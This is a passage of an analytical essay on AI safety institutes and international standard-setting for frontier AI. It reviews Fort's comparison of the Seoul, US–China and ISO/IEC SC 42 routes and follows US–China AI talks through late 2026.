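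The American government went furthest in putting innovation beside safety, and it did so by remaking a first-wave institute. Britain also changed its institute, but towards national security, which the forecast by Araujo and colleagues did not mention. The forecast also missed where the biggest shift would happen, because it assumed that new countries would bring new priorities while the founders stayed roughly as they were. Grouping institutes into "waves" by when they began encourages this assumption, but an institute without a legal mandate can change as soon as its government does.

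## How the institutes could set international standards, with or without China

An institute's testing methods can outlast a change of government if other countries adopt them as international standards. Fort's standards paper compares three groups of countries that could agree on such standards for frontier AI. The group that includes China is the hardest to bring together, but the paper's account of it is the easiest to check against later events, because the US and China have since held official talks on AI.

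### Why Fort wants the institutes involved

The gap that Cihon described in 2019 still existed when Fort wrote. Standards bodies had worked mostly on a common vocabulary for AI in general, and had only recently begun to address how organisations should manage its risks. They had done less on testing, and little specifically for frontier models.

Fort doubts that the existing bodies can fill this gap quickly enough. The most active is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations have equal votes. Its members propose what it works on. It is slow to agree on a standard and typically revises it only every five years, although it can start a revision earlier. By August 2024 it had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more, so speed seems a bigger problem than output. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their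 standards, which limits who can use them.

Fort finds the alternatives less promising. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also writes AI standards, but its participants are disproportionately American. The International Telecommunication Union belongs to the UN system, and critics say its procedures are too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals. Some major US companies have stopped taking part.

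Fort thinks the institutes could help set international standards because they have government status and technical staff who can do the underlying research. They also already work with each other across borders, and they can bring together companies, academics and other experts at home, then represent the public interest abroad.

These strengths make a better case for the institutes as advisers than as standard-setters, because being able to test a model doesn't mean being able to get forty countries to agree on a text. Fort describes a range of possible roles for them, from research and advice to acting as SDOs themselves "under the right circumstances".

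### Matching standards to groups of countries

Fort uses Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann's classification of standards by purpose. Foundational standards define terms. Process and management standards describe how an organisation should do things such as assess risks. Measurement and product testing standards cover how to test a system and how well it must perform, and Fort treats them as one type because they overlap so much for frontier AI. Interface and networking standards let different systems work together.

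She judges each group of countries by three criteria:

- **Responsiveness** is the ability to write standards quickly and revise them as AI changes.
- **Legitimacy** requires a wide range of participants, protection against capture by industry, and endorsement by all the relevant countries.
- **Expertise** is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements specific enough for someone to check.

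| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Types of standard it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement and testing |
| The US and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces |

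No model is best on every criterion, mainly because a wider membership improves legitimacy but slows the work down. The Seoul signatories, ten mostly rich countries and the EU, are similar enough to move fast but leave out most of the world. SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, with Brazil and India among its members. However, its delegates mostly come from general standards organisations and know less about AI than the institutes' staff.

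Fort therefore matches each model to the standards it suits best. A definition is only useful if nearly everyone adopts it, so it makes sense to accept SC 42's slower process. A safety threshold depends on how much risk a society will accept, and countries with similar values are more likely to agree on one.

Fort judges the US–China model to be more legitimate than the Seoul model, which is debatable because the US–China model could consist of two institutes negotiating behind closed doors. The judgement makes sense only if endorsement by the two leading AI powers matters more than the number of countries involved. That is a reasonable view for frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

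The low rating for expertise at SC 42 is harder to defend. It applies to the committee without the institutes, but the model's purpose is to have the institutes advise national delegations and nominate experts to the working groups. That should raise expertise to at least medium.

Fort also describes interface standards inconsistently. Her table gives "shared methods for interpretability" as the example, meaning ways of understanding what happens inside a model, but her text argues from interoperability, the ability of AI systems to work together across borders. Interoperability fits the category and the need for many countries to take part, while interpretability fits neither very well. Fort also reports that NIST thought interpretability needed more scientific work before anyone could standardise it. A common format for messages between AI agents would have been a better example.

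### One standard by three routes

Incident response plans show how much the choice of route affects the result. These plans set out who must act when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whom they must warn, and how they restore safe operation. According to Fort, NIST considered the plans urgent and ready for standardisation. She uses them as her example for the US–China model, but any of the three groups could write a standard for them.

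The Seoul signatories could probably agree on the most detailed version. Their institutes could use test results to decide how serious a failure must be before a developer has to report it, and adjust the threshold after a real incident. But Chinese developers would have had no say in the rules and would have little reason to follow them.

The US and China would probably agree on less, perhaps on what counts as a serious incident, which office sends the warning and the deadline for sending it. Even this would be valuable, because a government whose networks an AI system attacks needs to know whether the attack is an accident or a hostile act. The main difficulty is that a warning can reveal what a country's models can do, so each side would be tempted to define "serious" narrowly.

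At SC 42, a national standards body would propose the project and the other members would decide whether to accept it. Experts would draft the text, with the institutes advising. Many more countries would have a reason to use the resulting standard, but it would probably be quite general. A five-year wait for a revision would also be a serious problem if AI incidents changed in the meantime.

Fort thinks governments can set standards in several forums at once. In her "multi-track system", SC 42 could define what counts as an incident, the US and China could agree on warnings, and the Seoul group could add stricter reporting rules. The institutes would take part in every track and keep the texts consistent, since the three groups could otherwise easily end up with different definitions of an incident.

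### The "AISI effect"

Fort hopes that standards written by a few countries will spread to others. She calls this "the AISI effect", after the Brussels effect, in which companies around the world follow EU rules because they want to sell in the EU and find it cheaper to make one version of a product.

The comparison with the Brussels effect is only partly convincing, because that effect depends on binding law and access to a large market, whereas the institutes rely mostly on their reputation. Fort partly recognises this, since she expects the institutes' effect to be stronger if the countries involved make the standards binding. Reputation may be enough to spread a testing method that saves other governments work, but it is much less likely to spread a threshold that forces a developer to delay a profitable model.

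### Mandates, staff and progress since 2024

As they stood in 2024, the institutes could not have carried out most of this plan. Fort says the Seoul model would require most of them to have wider mandates, more staff and more knowledge of how standards bodies work. The UK institute's participation would matter most because it led the field, but standards were not part of its job. Even the SC 42 route, which she considers the easiest, might require wider mandates. ISO accepts only one organisation per country, so an institute would have to work through its national standards body.

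This fits poorly with the joint report, in which Araujo, Fort and Guest praised small institutes with few duties. An institute that negotiated with allies, dealt with China and advised SC 42 would need diplomats and standards specialists as well as testers. It would also have to consult widely to be legitimate, which requires the kind of procedure that Fort and her co-authors wanted institutes to avoid. The two papers are compatible if the institutes develop methods and leave other bodies to set the standards. The SC 42 route works that way, but under the Seoul model the institutes set the standards themselves.

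Governments have not given the institutes the wider mandates that Fort's plan needed, and the mandates of the British and American institutes have narrowed. The International Network, which works on measurement, is the closest thing to her Seoul model. Shared methods could later become standards, and Fort suggested that the Seoul group could submit its work to SC 42 to that end.

SC 42 has meanwhile continued to write general standards. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the organisations that audit companies' AI management. Both are process standards, which Fort had matched to the Seoul and US–China groups. In February 2026 the US institute began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including ways for agents to work together. Fort had matched that sort of interface standard to SC 42. Her matching may still be good advice,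 but it has been a poor guide to which body works on which standards. Governments and committees seem to take up whatever their members ask for.

### Fort's case for working with China

The US–China model differs from the other two in its purpose, which is to secure a minimum level of safety in both countries' leading companies. Its standards would therefore not need to be as strict as those of the Seoul group. Fort thinks that agreed standards could build trust between the two countries and reduce the pressure on each to cut corners to stay ahead.

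In 2024 China had no formal AISI, so it was unclear who would negotiate for it. Fort suggested two possible counterparts, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). CAICT had experience with standards for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security". China was also drafting tests that a generative AI model would have to pass before its developer could register it. This work showed that China could write AI standards, but rules about content have little to do with the cyber and biological risks that the British and American institutes were testing for.

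Fort mentioned rumours that China might create a closer equivalent to the AI safety institutes, and in February 2025 China launched CnAISDA. The association's members include CAICT and BAAI. One of its main purposes is to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, so foreign institutes have an obvious organisation to contact. However, CnAISDA is a network and not a government agency, so it may be able to discuss a standard but not commit the Chinese government to it.

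American suspicion was the larger obstacle. Fort cites Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment on China's record of trying to manipulate international organisations. She adds that China has used the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, to promote standards that favour it. She proposes negotiating in a small group, where China could not gain an advantage by winning over many other countries.

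China has its own reason to be suspicious, because most of the other members would be closer to the US. Fort would therefore accept a version with only the American institute and a Chinese counterpart. That would probably be easier to arrange, but it would exclude the other signatories, whom she expected to act as mediators.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Fort could point to one round of official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. The US called them "candid and constructive" and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between an American team of technical experts and a Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. This mismatch supports Fort's idea of pairing similar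 institutions, since two testing bodies would at least have had the same kind of expertise.

Fort thought preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025 might provide the political backing for her model, but they did not. The next step came in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

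The talks planned for September 2026 took place in New York, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report of a commerce ministry briefing. The ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reported. The two delegations were better matched than in Geneva, but economic officials led both. The ministry didn't mention CAISI or CnAISDA in its account, and it is unclear whether either helped behind the scenes.

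The main results came a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

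This outcome is the best support for Fort's paper so far. She picked incident response as a subject on which the US and China could usefully agree, and two years later they chose to start with it. But they created a channel, not a standard. An incident standard would supply the details that Berkowitz found missing, and the institutes could help write it.

Even the terminology still needs to be settled. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

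Bessent went further towards Fort's proposal in a speech on 10 November, when he raised the institutes' own subject, model testing. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He didn't mention testing methods in his account of the meeting, and it is unclear whether a separate November round of the dialogue took place.

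### The case against the talks

A sceptic could reasonably say that the two governments have agreed only to things that require little of them. Neither has to slow a model's development, let the other inspect it or publish a test result. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

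Sharing test methods also has risks. A good test for cyberattack skills can show a rival how to get more out of its own models, and a detailed incident report may expose a weakness. Neither the US nor China could easily check whether the other was following an agreed standard. Bessent himself argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. The US institute has also assessed Chinese models without a standards agreement, so American officials may see little need for one.

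These objections are strong against ambitious agreements, such as shared limits on what a model may do, but weaker against a common procedure for warnings. Such a procedure would need little access to the other side's models and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Some supporters wanted to go much further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, called for the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

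The most practical worry is that the AI talks depend on the wider US-China relationship. They began inside trade negotiations, so either side could suspend them over tariffs or chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. A working relationship between CAISI and CnAISDA might survive a trade dispute better, since technical staff could keep comparing methods while ministers argued, but both bodies would need their governments' permission to talk.
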